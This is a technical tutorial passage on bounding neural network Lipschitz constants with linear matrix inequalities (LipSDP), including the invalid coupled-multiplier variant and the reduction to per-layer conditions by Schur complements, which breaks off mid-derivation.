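# Linear matrix inequalities for certifying neural network robustness, and their reduction to layer-by-layer conditions with Schur complements

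## What a robustness certificate claims and what a matrix inequality is

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that changes the prediction. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction. One family of certificates uses a tool from control theory called a linear matrix inequality, which is a condition on a symmetric matrix. For a deep network this matrix is large, with a row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron. Schur complements, a standard tool from linear algebra, split the condition into a chain of smaller ones, one per layer.

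In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of such perturbations to two groups working independently in 2013 and 2014. Battista Biggio's group treated the problem as one of security and showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time. Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". As a partial explanation, the group bounded how much each layer can amplify a change in its input and found that the bounds were very large.

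### Certificates and failed attacks

An attack is a search for an adversarial perturbation. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed search is little evidence of robustness, because a better one may succeed. Brau and colleagues recount that researchers repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbations an attack can find, has the same limit because the attack only approximates the worst case. The training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

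A certificate has to cover infinitely many perturbations at once, which no amount of testing can do. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because its distance to the decision boundary has a closed formula, but tiny perturbations may still fool it. A certificate also doesn't make a prediction correct. If the network is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate proves that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

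### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Write f(x) for the vector of scores at input x. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, with both changes measured here in Euclidean length. Any number L at least as large as this constant satisfies

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose class y wins at x with margin m, the lead of its score over the runner-up. For the prediction to change, some other class j must catch up, so the gap f_y − f_j, which is at least m at x, has to shrink to zero. This gap is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The second vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length d in the scores therefore moves the gap by at most √2·d, and the worst case is the one where score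 y falls exactly as much as score j rises. An input change of length r moves the scores by at most L·r and the gap by at most √2·L·r. Class y keeps its lead as long as that is less than m, which gives the certified radius

r = m / (√2 · L).

For a margin of 2, the radius is 2/(1.414 × 4) = 0.354 with L = 4 and 0.471 with L = 3. The network and image are the same in both cases, and the radius grows by a third only because the proof gives a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant. An overestimate of the constant keeps the certificate valid but makes the certified radius smaller, while an underestimate would make the certificate false.

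Euclidean length combines the changes in all coordinates, so how small these radii are in practice depends on the number of coordinates. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 2/255 of the brightness range, a common test, gives a Euclidean change of 0.435. The certificate with L = 3 covers all such changes, but the one with L = 4 does not.

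The margin alone does not prove robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56 and for a network built to have a small known Lipschitz constant. The ResNet's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the other network had a certified radius of about 0.24. The formula is attractive because, although L is difficult to find, once it is known the certificate for any input takes only one run of the network, whose scores give the margin.

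### Why the exact constant is out of reach and the easy bound is loose

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two weight matrices and ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time for every such network. The difficulty arises because each ReLU neuron is either on or off. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, but the number of candidate patterns doubles with each added neuron.

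The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard even to approximate. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives a mixed-integer programming method that finds the exact constant over a limited region, but its running time can grow very quickly. The paper also shows that, for two norms other than the Euclidean one, it is hard to approximate the constant even to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers the Euclidean norm as well and shows that approximation within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a fixed factor of the true constant on every network. This includes semidefinite programming, so matrix inequalities must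 give poor bounds on some networks.

The easy bound multiplies the layers' own constants. A weight matrix W stretches its most sensitive input direction by its largest singular value, written ‖W‖, and stretches no direction more. ReLU never increases the distance between two points. Lipschitz constants multiply at worst when functions follow one another (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof), and so a network with weight matrices W_1 to W_l has a Lipschitz constant of at most

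‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_l‖.

This is the norm-product bound. It takes little computation and is always valid, but Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) call it "extremely loose" in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*.

A small network shows why. Let W_1 double the first coordinate and W_2 double the second, each leaving the other coordinate unchanged, with a ReLU on each coordinate in between. Each matrix has largest singular value 2, so the norm-product bound is 4. But the network doubles each coordinate only once, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. The bound would be exact only if the direction that the first layer stretches most became, after the activation, the direction that the next layer stretches most.

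In trained networks this rarely happens. Scaman and Virmaux estimated the size of the overestimate in a simplified model where each matrix has one dominant, random direction. The activation layer can only shrink coordinates or switch them off, and the best alignment it can produce between two random directions tends to 1/π as the layers get wider. Each activation layer then contributes a factor of about π to the overestimate, which for five weight matrices comes to π⁴, or roughly 100. Real matrices have more than one large singular value and their directions are not independent, so a tighter bound could reduce the estimate by at most about this factor, and may reduce it by less.

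Scaman and Virmaux proposed an improved bound, SeqLip, that treats neighbouring layers in pairs. For layers of realistic width, they had to compute it by a greedy search. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues objected in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the greedy result can fall below the true constant. This is a serious objection because a certificate needs a guaranteed upper bound on that constant.

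### Other ways to certify

Much of the work on certification checks directly, without a Lipschitz constant, whether the prediction holds for every input in a given region around one image. Exact solvers always find a proof or a counterexample if they have enough time. Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, which is fast but may not settle the question. The strongest tools combine the two, splitting undecided neurons into cases and propagating bounds again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tools, running on graphics processors, again performed best in the field's annual contest. It also reports that on six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions with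 1,000 seconds allowed for each, and on 14% of the questions for the hardest network.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input, takes a majority vote, and derives a radius from how decisive the vote was. It treats the network as a black box, but its certificate applies to the voting procedure rather than the network itself, and holds only with high probability. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) puts the number of network runs needed at thousands to tens of thousands per image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of certificate on the same network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz certificate, and by then it was about 2,000 times slower. The analytic variant in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing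 for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster. For perturbations measured in Euclidean length, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and networks built around a Lipschitz bound as the two leading approaches.

Matrix inequality methods certify robustness by bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. One calculation gives a deterministic bound that holds for every input. Because this bound must cover the worst pair of inputs anywhere, a local verifier can often prove a stronger guarantee for a particular image.

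### Positive definite matrices, LMIs and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix Q defines a quadratic form, the number zᵀQz for each vector z. If Q is two by two, with rows (p, q) and (q, r), the form is p·z₁² + 2q·z₁z₂ + r·z₂². When p is positive, completing the square turns this into

p · (z₁ + (q/p)·z₂)² + (r − q²/p) · z₂².

The form is positive for every nonzero z exactly when p > 0 and r − q²/p > 0. A matrix with this property is positive definite. A positive semidefinite matrix may also give zero for some nonzero z, but never a negative number. (The quantity r − q²/p is the smallest example of a Schur complement.)

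A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, is the requirement that a symmetric matrix be positive definite or semidefinite when its entries depend affinely on some unknowns, that is, as constants plus fixed multiples of the unknowns. Take

```
[ s  1 ]
[ 1  t ]
```

with unknowns s and t. By the rule above it is semidefinite exactly when s is positive and t ≥ 1/s. Every entry is as simple as can be, yet the solutions fill the region above a hyperbola, so an LMI can express conditions that no finite list of ordinary linear inequalities can. The region is convex, and this holds for every LMI: the quadratic form of an average of two matrices is the average of their forms, so if both are never negative, neither is the average.

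A semidefinite program, or SDP, optimises a linear objective over the solutions of an LMI. Minimising s + t in the example gives s = t = 1 and the value 2. The form is then (z₁ + z₂)², which is zero at z = (1, −1). As in this example, the optimum typically lies on the boundary, where the matrix is semidefinite but not definite. Because the problem is convex, any local optimum is also global. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, observed that a few special LMI problems can be solved by formula and that computers can solve the rest "numerically very efficiently", though the computing time can still grow steeply with the size of the matrix.

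### Proving one quadratic inequality from others

Certificates take this form because everything involved is quadratic. Squaring the Lipschitz condition and dividing by L² gives

‖Δx‖² − F · ‖Δy‖² ≥ 0, with F = 1/L²,

where Δx is the difference between two inputs and Δy the difference between the two outputs. A larger F means a smaller and therefore better L. The weights enter linearly and cause no trouble. The activation functions are the obstacle, and Fazlyab and colleagues dealt with it by replacing each function with a quadratic inequality that it obeys. Anything they can prove from the inequalities alone then holds for the network too.

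The smallest possible case is a network with one input and one neuron, y = 3h with h = ReLU(x). Its Lipschitz constant is plainly 3, and the method should find that. ReLU is slope-restricted: the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. So Δh never has the opposite sign to Δx and never exceeds it in size, which is to say

Δh · (Δx − Δh) ≥ 0.

That is the known inequality. The wanted one is Δx² − 9F·Δh² ≥ 0. Now subtract the known one from the wanted one, with some nonnegative weight λ, called a multiplier:

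Δx² − 9F·Δh² − λ·Δh·(Δx − Δh).

If this remainder is nonnegative for all values of Δx and Δh, including pairs that no ReLU could produce, the proof is complete. The wanted expression equals the remainder plus λ times something nonnegative. And "nonnegative for all values" is just the statement that the matrix of the remainder is positive semidefinite:

```
[  1      -λ/2   ]
[ -λ/2    λ - 9F ]
```

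The matrix's entries are affine in λ and F, so the condition is an LMI, and finding the largest F is a semidefinite program. The rule for two by two matrices reduces the condition to λ − 9F − λ²/4 ≥ 0. F is largest at λ = 2, which gives F = 1/9 and L = 3, the exact constant. The remainder is then the square (Δx − Δh)².

Other multipliers give a looser bound or none. With λ = 1, the largest F is 1/12, so the method proves L = 3.46, which is valid but looser. With λ = 5, λ − λ²/4 is negative, so no positive F works. This failure comes from the choice of multiplier, since the network's constant is still 3.

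The S-lemma, a classical theorem, states that if some point satisfies a single known inequality strictly, the wanted inequality follows from it exactly when a suitable multiplier exists. With several known inequalities, suitable multipliers still give a valid proof, but the wanted inequality can follow from them even when no such multipliers exist. A real network has one inequality per neuron, so this is one source of conservatism, the gap between the bound a method proves and the true constant. The slope condition is another source, because it admits many functions besides the actual activation and the bound has to hold for all of them.

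The gain over the norm-product bound can still be large. In the network above, where each matrix doubles a different coordinate, setting the multipliers to 1/2 for the first neuron and 2 for the second proves F = 1/4, and hence L = 2, which is the exact constant. The norm-product bound was 4. If both neurons must share a multiplier, the best provable bound is 2.5.

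## Writing the whole network as one linear matrix inequality

The proof for a single neuron extends to a network of any depth. Each hidden neuron contributes one known inequality with its own multiplier, and the remainder becomes a quadratic form in the changes at all layers. Replacing a nonlinear function with a quadratic inequality is a technique that long predates deep learning. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) traces it to robust control, the study of systems whose parts are only partly known, and cites work by Zames from 1966.

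### From one neuron to one layer

Run the network on two inputs, x and x′. Write z_i for the vector of outputs of hidden layer i, with z_0 = x, and v_i for the numbers that enter the activation functions of that layer. Then

v_i = W_i · z_{i−1} + b_i and z_i = φ(v_i),

where φ applies the activation function to each coordinate and b_i is a vector of constants called biases. The last layer has no activation function, so the scores are y = W_l · z_{l−1} + b_l. As before, Δ marks the difference between the two runs.

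For one neuron whose activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, the slope condition is the inequality already used for a single ReLU:

Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

The left side is the quadratic form of the matrix

```
[  0    1/2 ]
[ 1/2   -1  ]
```

at the vector (Δv, Δz). This matrix is not semidefinite. At (0, 1), for example, the form is −1, which would mean an output that moves while the input stands still. The slope condition rules such pairs out, and that is all the method will ever know about the activation function. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all satisfy it (a later section takes up slopes other than 0 to 1).

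For a whole layer, multiply the condition of each neuron by a nonnegative multiplier and add the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of Λ_i, the sum is

Δz_iᵀ Λ_i (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this weighted sum the standard description of a ReLU layer in work on Lipschitz bounds. The sum is nonnegative for every nonnegative choice of Λ_i, because each of its terms is nonnegative.

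Now put in the layer equation. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and Δv_i = W_i · Δz_{i−1}. The condition becomes

Δz_iᵀ Λ_i W_i Δz_{i−1} − Δz_iᵀ Λ_i Δz_i ≥ 0.

The activation function no longer appears, leaving a quadratic inequality between the changes at two neighbouring layers, in which the weights are known and the multipliers are unknown.

### The joint condition and its proof

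The wanted inequality is ‖Δx‖² − F·‖Δy‖² ≥ 0, and the last layer gives Δy = W_l · Δz_{l−1}. Subtract the conditions of all l − 1 hidden layers from it. The remainder is

‖Δx‖² − F·‖W_l Δz_{l−1}‖² − Σ (Δz_iᵀ Λ_i W_i Δz_{i−1} − Δz_iᵀ Λ_i Δz_i),

with the sum running over i from 1 to l − 1. It is a quadratic form in the long vector that stacks Δx, Δz_1 and so on up to Δz_{l−1}. For a network with three weight matrices, and so two hidden layers, its matrix is

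```
[  I             -1/2 W_1ᵀ Λ_1     0                  ]
[ -1/2 Λ_1 W_1    Λ_1             -1/2 W_2ᵀ Λ_2       ]
[  0             -1/2 Λ_2 W_2      Λ_2 - F W_3ᵀ W_3   ]
```

The diagonal blocks come from the squared terms. The off-diagonal blocks contain halves because each product of changes at two different layers appears twice in a symmetric matrix, once on either side of the diagonal. The two zeros appear because no inequality links the input directly to the second hidden layer. Each further hidden layer adds one diagonal block and a pair of blocks beside it, so the matrix is block tridiagonal at any depth.

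The joint condition is that this matrix is positive semidefinite for some F > 0 and some nonnegative diagonal matrices Λ_1 to Λ_{l−1}. As in the one-neuron case, this is an LMI, and maximising F is a semidefinite program. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced this program in 2019 and called it LipSDP.

That a solution gives a valid bound takes only a few lines to prove. By construction, for any two inputs,

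‖Δx‖² − F·‖Δy‖² = (remainder) + (weighted sum of slope conditions).

The remainder is nonnegative because the matrix is semidefinite. The weighted sum is nonnegative because the activation functions satisfy the slope condition and the multipliers are nonnegative. Hence F·‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖², and taking square roots gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ L·‖Δx‖ with L = 1/√F. This bound holds for any two inputs.

The same condition appears in several forms in the literature. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses the form above but requires the matrix to be positive definite, which is slightly stronger than the proof needs. Fazlyab and colleagues minimise ρ = L² instead of maximising F, with all signs reversed and a multiplier matrix T. Dividing their matrix by −ρ turns it into the one above, with F = 1/ρ and Λ = 2T/ρ. Anyone comparing multipliers across papers has to make this conversion first.

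The joint condition can always match the norm-product bound. With one hidden layer, it does so when every multiplier is 2/‖W_1‖² and F is 1/(‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖)². Replacing each matrix by its largest singular value cannot increase the remainder, and leaves the square (‖Δx‖ − ‖Δz_1‖/‖W_1‖)², which is never negative. The same construction works for deeper networks, one layer at a time. The best bound from LipSDP is therefore never worse than the norm-product bound, and the size of any improvement depends on the network.

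### Two small networks

Two networks, each with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output, show the best and the worst case and will serve as test cases from here on. Both have zero biases and the first weight matrix W_1 = (1, −1)ᵀ, so the hidden neurons compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x).

- Network A has W_2 = (1, 1) and computes p + q = |x|.
- Network B has W_2 = (1, −1) and computes p − q = x.

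In both cases, the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the norm-product bound is 2 because every weight matrix has largest singular value √2.

With one shared multiplier, Λ_1 = λI, the joint matrix of network A is

```
[  1      -λ/2     λ/2  ]
[ -λ/2    λ - F    -F   ]
[  λ/2     -F     λ - F ]
```

To see when it is semidefinite, write Δd for Δp − Δq and Δs for Δp + Δq. Completing the square turns the form into

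(Δx − (λ/2)·Δd)² + (λ/2)·(1 − λ/2)·Δd² + (λ/2 − F)·Δs².

This is nonnegative for all changes exactly when λ lies between 0 and 2 and F is at most λ/2. The best choice is λ = 2 with F = 1, which gives L = 1, the exact constant and half the norm-product bound. Choosing λ = 1 gives only L = 1.41, and λ = 3 gives no bound. With λ = 2 and F = 1, the form is the single square (Δx − Δd)², so the matrix is semidefinite but not definite, and the stricter version of the condition proves every L above 1 but not L = 1.

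For network B the signs of the two F entries off the diagonal change:

```
[  1      -λ/2     λ/2  ]
[ -λ/2    λ - F     F   ]
[  λ/2      F     λ - F ]
```

The form becomes

(Δx − (λ/2)·Δd)² + (λ/2 − λ²/4 − F)·Δd² + (λ/2)·Δs².

Now F can be at most λ/2 − λ²/4. This is largest at λ = 1, where it equals 1/4, so the best bound is L = 2. This is the same bound we get by multiplying the two norms, although the network returns its input and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

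No choice of multipliers can lower the certified bound below 2. The certificate uses only the weights and the slope condition, so it must hold for any activation function that satisfies that condition. The identity function does, because its slope is 1 everywhere. With the identity in place of ReLU, network B computes x − (−x) = 2x, whose Lipschitz constant is 2.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the ratios Δz/Δv for the two neurons. Then Δy = (s₁ − s₂)·Δx for network A and Δy = (s₁ + s₂)·Δx for network B. The slope condition lets each ratio take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the other. The worst case for A is one neuron fully on and the other off. A real pair of inputs produces this combination, so the bound is exact. The worst case for B is both neurons fully on, which never happens because the neurons receive x and −x, so their ratios always add up to 1.

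The method can't detect this because the biases cancel early in the derivation. With a bias of 1 on both hidden neurons, network B would compute ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x for x between −1 and 1. This modified network has the same weight matrices and therefore the same joint condition, but its true constant is 2. Any bound for B below 2 has to take into account the biases, which do not appear in the joint condition.

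### How many multipliers to use

LipSDP can use one multiplier for every hidden neuron, which Fazlyab and colleagues call LipSDP-Neuron, or one for every hidden layer, which they call LipSDP-Layer. In LipSDP-Layer, each Λ_i is a multiple of the identity matrix. A network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each has 500 multipliers in LipSDP-Neuron and five in LipSDP-Layer. LipSDP-Layer is a special case of LipSDP-Neuron, so its bound is valid but may be looser.

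Sharing a multiplier does not loosen the bound on networks A and B, where the two neurons play symmetric roles. In the earlier network whose matrices each double a different coordinate, it raised the bound from 2 to 2.5. The two neurons in that network need quite different multipliers, because one has its factor of 2 before the activation and the other has it after.

### The coupled multipliers that turned out to be invalid

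The third variant in the 2019 paper, LipSDP-Network, added a multiplier for every pair of hidden neurons. For the network with 500 hidden neurons, this gives 125,250 unknowns. LipSDP-Network relies on a false inequality, although the paper presented it as the most accurate of the three variants.

The claim was that the slope condition also holds between neurons. For neurons j and k it reads

(Δz_j − Δz_k) · ((Δv_j − Δv_k) − (Δz_j − Δz_k)) ≥ 0.

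A similar statement is true. If two neurons apply the same activation function to inputs v_j and v_k, then (v_j, z_j) and (v_k, z_k) lie on the same graph, and the line through them has a slope between 0 and 1. But the inequality above is about changes. The change in a neuron's output depends on its input's starting value as well as on how far the input moves, and the inputs of two neurons generally start from different values.

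An example with two ReLU neurons refutes the claim that the left side is never negative. If one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. The input changes differ by 0 and the output changes by 1, so the left side is 1·(0 − 1) = −1, or −2 in the doubled scaling of the original paper.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a counterexample of this kind. (Their printed inputs start one neuron at −1.5, which gives −3, not the stated −2. Starting it at −1 gives −2, and either value refutes the claim.) In the original proof, Fazlyab and colleagues correctly prove the pairwise inequality for a single function applied to every coordinate. They then wrongly apply it to the shifted functions φ(v + δ) − φ(v), where δ is the change in the input. These functions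 differ from neuron to neuron because v does. In the example, the same δ = 1 changes the output by 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other, which no single function of δ can do.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues also constructed a network for which the program certifies a false L. The network has two tanh neurons and follows the cosine function to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2, so its true constant is about 1. Each neuron receives −x plus a constant, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The pairwise inequality then reduces to −(Δz_1 − Δz_2)² ≥ 0, which would force their outputs to change by the same amount too. Since the network outputs the difference of the two neurons plus a constant, its output could then never change. The program therefore certifies an L arbitrarily close to zero, which makes any certified radius computed from it worthless.

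Their correction is to keep Λ_i diagonal. Xu and Sivaranjani also treat LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer as the valid variants, and their own joint condition corresponds to LipSDP-Neuron. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) notes that the published LipSDP paper "falsely used full matrix multipliers". The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues doesn't mention this error. It states LipSDP correctly, with diagonal multipliers only, but attributes that set to the 2019 paper, whose published theorem uses a larger, invalid set.

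Neurons can still be coupled, though not in this way. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that any two ReLU neurons satisfy

(Δv_1 − Δv_2)² + 2·Δz_1·Δz_2 ≥ 0.

If the two inputs move in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are nonnegative. If they move in opposite directions, the product Δz_1·Δz_2 can be negative, but it is never less than Δv_1·Δv_2, and the left side is still at least Δv_1² + Δv_2². The two-neuron counterexample to the 2019 inequality satisfies this one, with a value of 0.

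The authors first conjectured that the weighted slope conditions include every quadratic inequality that holds for changes in a ReLU layer, but then found examples in which a larger set gives a tighter Lipschitz bound. Their description of the complete set involves 4ⁿ conditions for n neurons, or over a million for a layer of ten. Each condition requires a quadratic form to be nonnegative on all vectors without negative entries. The authors therefore expect practical programs to use subsets of the complete set.

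Even the complete set of inequalities would leave the bound for network B at 2. When both neurons have positive inputs in both runs, ReLU is the identity, so every inequality that holds for all changes in a ReLU layer also holds for the identity. Extra inequalities can recover what the method loses by adding up conditions with fixed multipliers, but not the information lost with the biases.

### What the 2019 experiments showed

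Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method on networks with five hidden layers, trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST with over 97% accuracy. They compared it with SeqLip, the greedy method described earlier, and with CPLip, Combettes and Pesquet's method, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than either, and this result still holds because the variant is valid.

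The paper also reports that the bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constant, on the grounds that they are close to a "naive lower bound", the largest singular value of the product W_l · … · W_1. But this number can exceed the true constant of a ReLU network. In network B, the product is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, and the true constant is 1.

The number is a lower bound on the result of LipSDP. Replacing every activation with the identity turns the network into the linear map with this matrix, which the certificate must also cover. So the experiment showed that LipSDP came close to the best that any certificate based only on weights and slopes could achieve on those networks. That is a good result, but it leaves open how far the true constants were below LipSDP's bounds.

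The results for the coupled variant have to be discarded because the inequality behind them is false, so the computed values of L are not valid upper bounds. The experiment coupled increasing numbers of random pairs of neurons in a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Coupling more pairs adds unknowns to the program, which can lower the minimum value of L but not raise it, so the smaller values looked like greater accuracy.

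Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer later compared the LipSDP bound with the norm-product bound on random networks with 32 neurons per layer, scaling the weights so that the norm-product bound was always 1. The LipSDP bound was lower at every depth they plotted, and the gap widened as they went from two layers to eight, which is consistent with the alignment argument in the previous section.

### Why the cost grows so quickly

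The 2019 paper also reported how long the programs took on an ordinary processor with 16 GB of memory. Some of the times for networks with one hidden layer are listed below in seconds.

| Hidden neurons | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 200.9 | 146.1 |
| 3,000 | 734.6 | 473.3 |

With one multiplier per neuron, a sixfold increase in neurons made the solving time about 140 times as long, which is between quadratic and cubic growth. The variant in the last column has only one multiplier for a network with one hidden layer, but with 3,000 neurons it still took almost two thirds as long as the version with 3,000 multipliers. Reducing the number of unknowns does not reduce the size of the matrix that the solver has to keep semidefinite.

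Adding layers enlarges the same matrix, which has one row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron. Ten more layers of 100 neurons add 1,000 rows. The memory needed to store a full matrix grows with the square of the number of rows, and the work of factorising it grows with the cube. With one multiplier per neuron, the number of unknowns also increases, and Pauli, Koch and colleagues estimate that the computing time of semidefinite solvers grows roughly with the cube of that number. By that estimate, doubling the depth of a network multiplies the computing time by about eight.

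The largest network in the 2019 paper had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and LipSDP-Neuron bounded its Lipschitz constant in about 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds, instead of solving the joint condition for the whole network. A full matrix for 50,000 neurons has 2.5 billion entries and would take up 20 GB in standard precision, more than the machine had. Multiplying the bounds is valid because a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its pieces' constants. The pieces can also be bounded in parallel. But each cut reintroduces the looseness of the norm-product bound at that point, and cutting between all the layers gives the norm-product bound itself.

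Image networks reach the limit sooner because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, and the joint condition can cover it only as an ordinary layer with a very large weight matrix. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer tried LipSDP on small convolutional networks with inputs of 14 by 14 pixels, using a laptop with 32 GB of memory. It ran out of memory on all but the smallest network, which had two layers with eight channels, or 1,568 numbers per layer.

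*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes LipSDP's bounds as often tight, but still gives the growth of the matrix with depth as the reason for faster methods. A later section compares these methods.

Most of that large matrix is zero, however. With 100 hidden layers, it has 101 blocks along the diagonal and 10,201 in total, but at most 301 (about 3%) are nonzero. Standard solvers can't take full advantage of this because they work with the inverse of the matrix, and the inverse of a block tridiagonal matrix is generally full. Schur complements avoid the large inverse by removing one layer at a time.

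## Removing layers one at a time with Schur complements

The joint condition requires that a quadratic form in the changes at all layers is never negative. For two variables, we checked this by completing the square, which collected every term containing one variable into a square and left a simpler form in the other. The same step works when each variable is the vector of changes at a whole layer.

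### The Schur complement lemma

Split a vector into two parts, u and w, and split a symmetric matrix to match:

```
[ A    B ]
[ Bᵀ   C ]
```

Its quadratic form is uᵀAu + 2uᵀBw + wᵀCw. If A is positive definite, it has an inverse, and the form equals

(u + A⁻¹Bw)ᵀ A (u + A⁻¹Bw) + wᵀ(C − BᵀA⁻¹B)w.

We can check this by expanding the first term, which gives uᵀAu, the mixed term 2uᵀBw and an extra term wᵀBᵀA⁻¹Bw that the second term cancels. The matrix S = C − BᵀA⁻¹B is the Schur complement of A. By the lemma, the whole matrix is positive definite exactly when A and S both are.

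If A and S are positive definite, neither term can be negative, and their sum is zero only if w = 0 and therefore u = 0. Conversely, if the whole matrix is positive definite, setting w = 0 shows that A is too. For any nonzero w, setting u = −A⁻¹Bw makes the first term zero, so wᵀSw equals the value of the whole form, which is positive.

*What Is the Schur Complement of a Matrix?* (2023) traces the name to Emilie Haynsworth, who coined it in 1968 in reference to a result on determinants that Schur published in 1917. The operation is ordinary Gaussian elimination, and each round produces a Schur complement. For example, solving two linear equations by substituting one into the other involves computing one.

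### From the input to the last hidden layer

In the joint matrix, the block that belongs to the input is I. Its only nonzero neighbour is −½W_1ᵀΛ_1, so eliminating the input changes a single block, the one for the first hidden layer, by −¼Λ_1W_1W_1ᵀΛ_1. For a network with three weight matrices, this leaves

```
[ M_1             -1/2 W_2ᵀ Λ_2      ]
[ -1/2 Λ_2 W_2     Λ_2 - F W_3ᵀ W_3  ]
```

where M_1 = Λ_1 − ¼Λ_1W_1W_1ᵀΛ_1. The matrix has the same pattern as before but one layer fewer, and M_1 now stands where I stood. Eliminating the first hidden layer in the same way leaves M_2 − F·W_3ᵀW_3, with M_2 = Λ_2 − ¼Λ_2W_2M_1⁻¹W_2ᵀΛ_2.

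At any depth the recursion is

M_0 = I,

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i for i = 1, …, l − 1,

and the final condition is that M_{l−1} − F·W_lᵀW_l be positive definite. The M_i are the stage matrices. Each has one row per neuron of its own layer.

For fixed multipliers and a fixed F > 0, the joint matrix is positive definite if and only if M_1 to M_{l−2} are positive definite and the final condition holds. To prove this, let Q_i be the matrix that remains after eliminating the input and the hidden layers before layer i. Q_0 is the joint matrix, the top left block of Q_i is M_i for every i below l − 1, and Q_{l−1} is the matrix in the final condition. By the lemma, Q_i is positive definite exactly when M_i and Q_{i+1} are. Applying this from Q_0 to Q_{l−1} gives the result. If some M_i is not positive definite, the elimination stops there, but then Q_i is not positive definite,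 so neither is Q_0. The list can omit M_{l−1} because F·W_lᵀW_l is positive semidefinite, so the final condition already implies that M_{l−1} is positive definite.

Xu and Sivaranjani state this equivalence for LipSDP and call it an exact decomposition. Unlike splitting a network into pieces, it loses no accuracy.

Removing layers one at a time greatly reduces computation, even when the multipliers are given and only need to be checked. For a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the joint matrix has 10,100 rows, and factorising it as a full matrix takes on the order of 10¹² operations. The recursion works with about 100 matrices of 100 rows each, which takes on the order of 10⁸ operations in total. It also needs to keep only one stage matrix in memory at a time.

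F appears only in the final condition, so a single pass also gives the best bound for the chosen multipliers. Consider the matrix

```
[ M_{l-1}     √F W_lᵀ ]
[ √F W_l      I       ]
```

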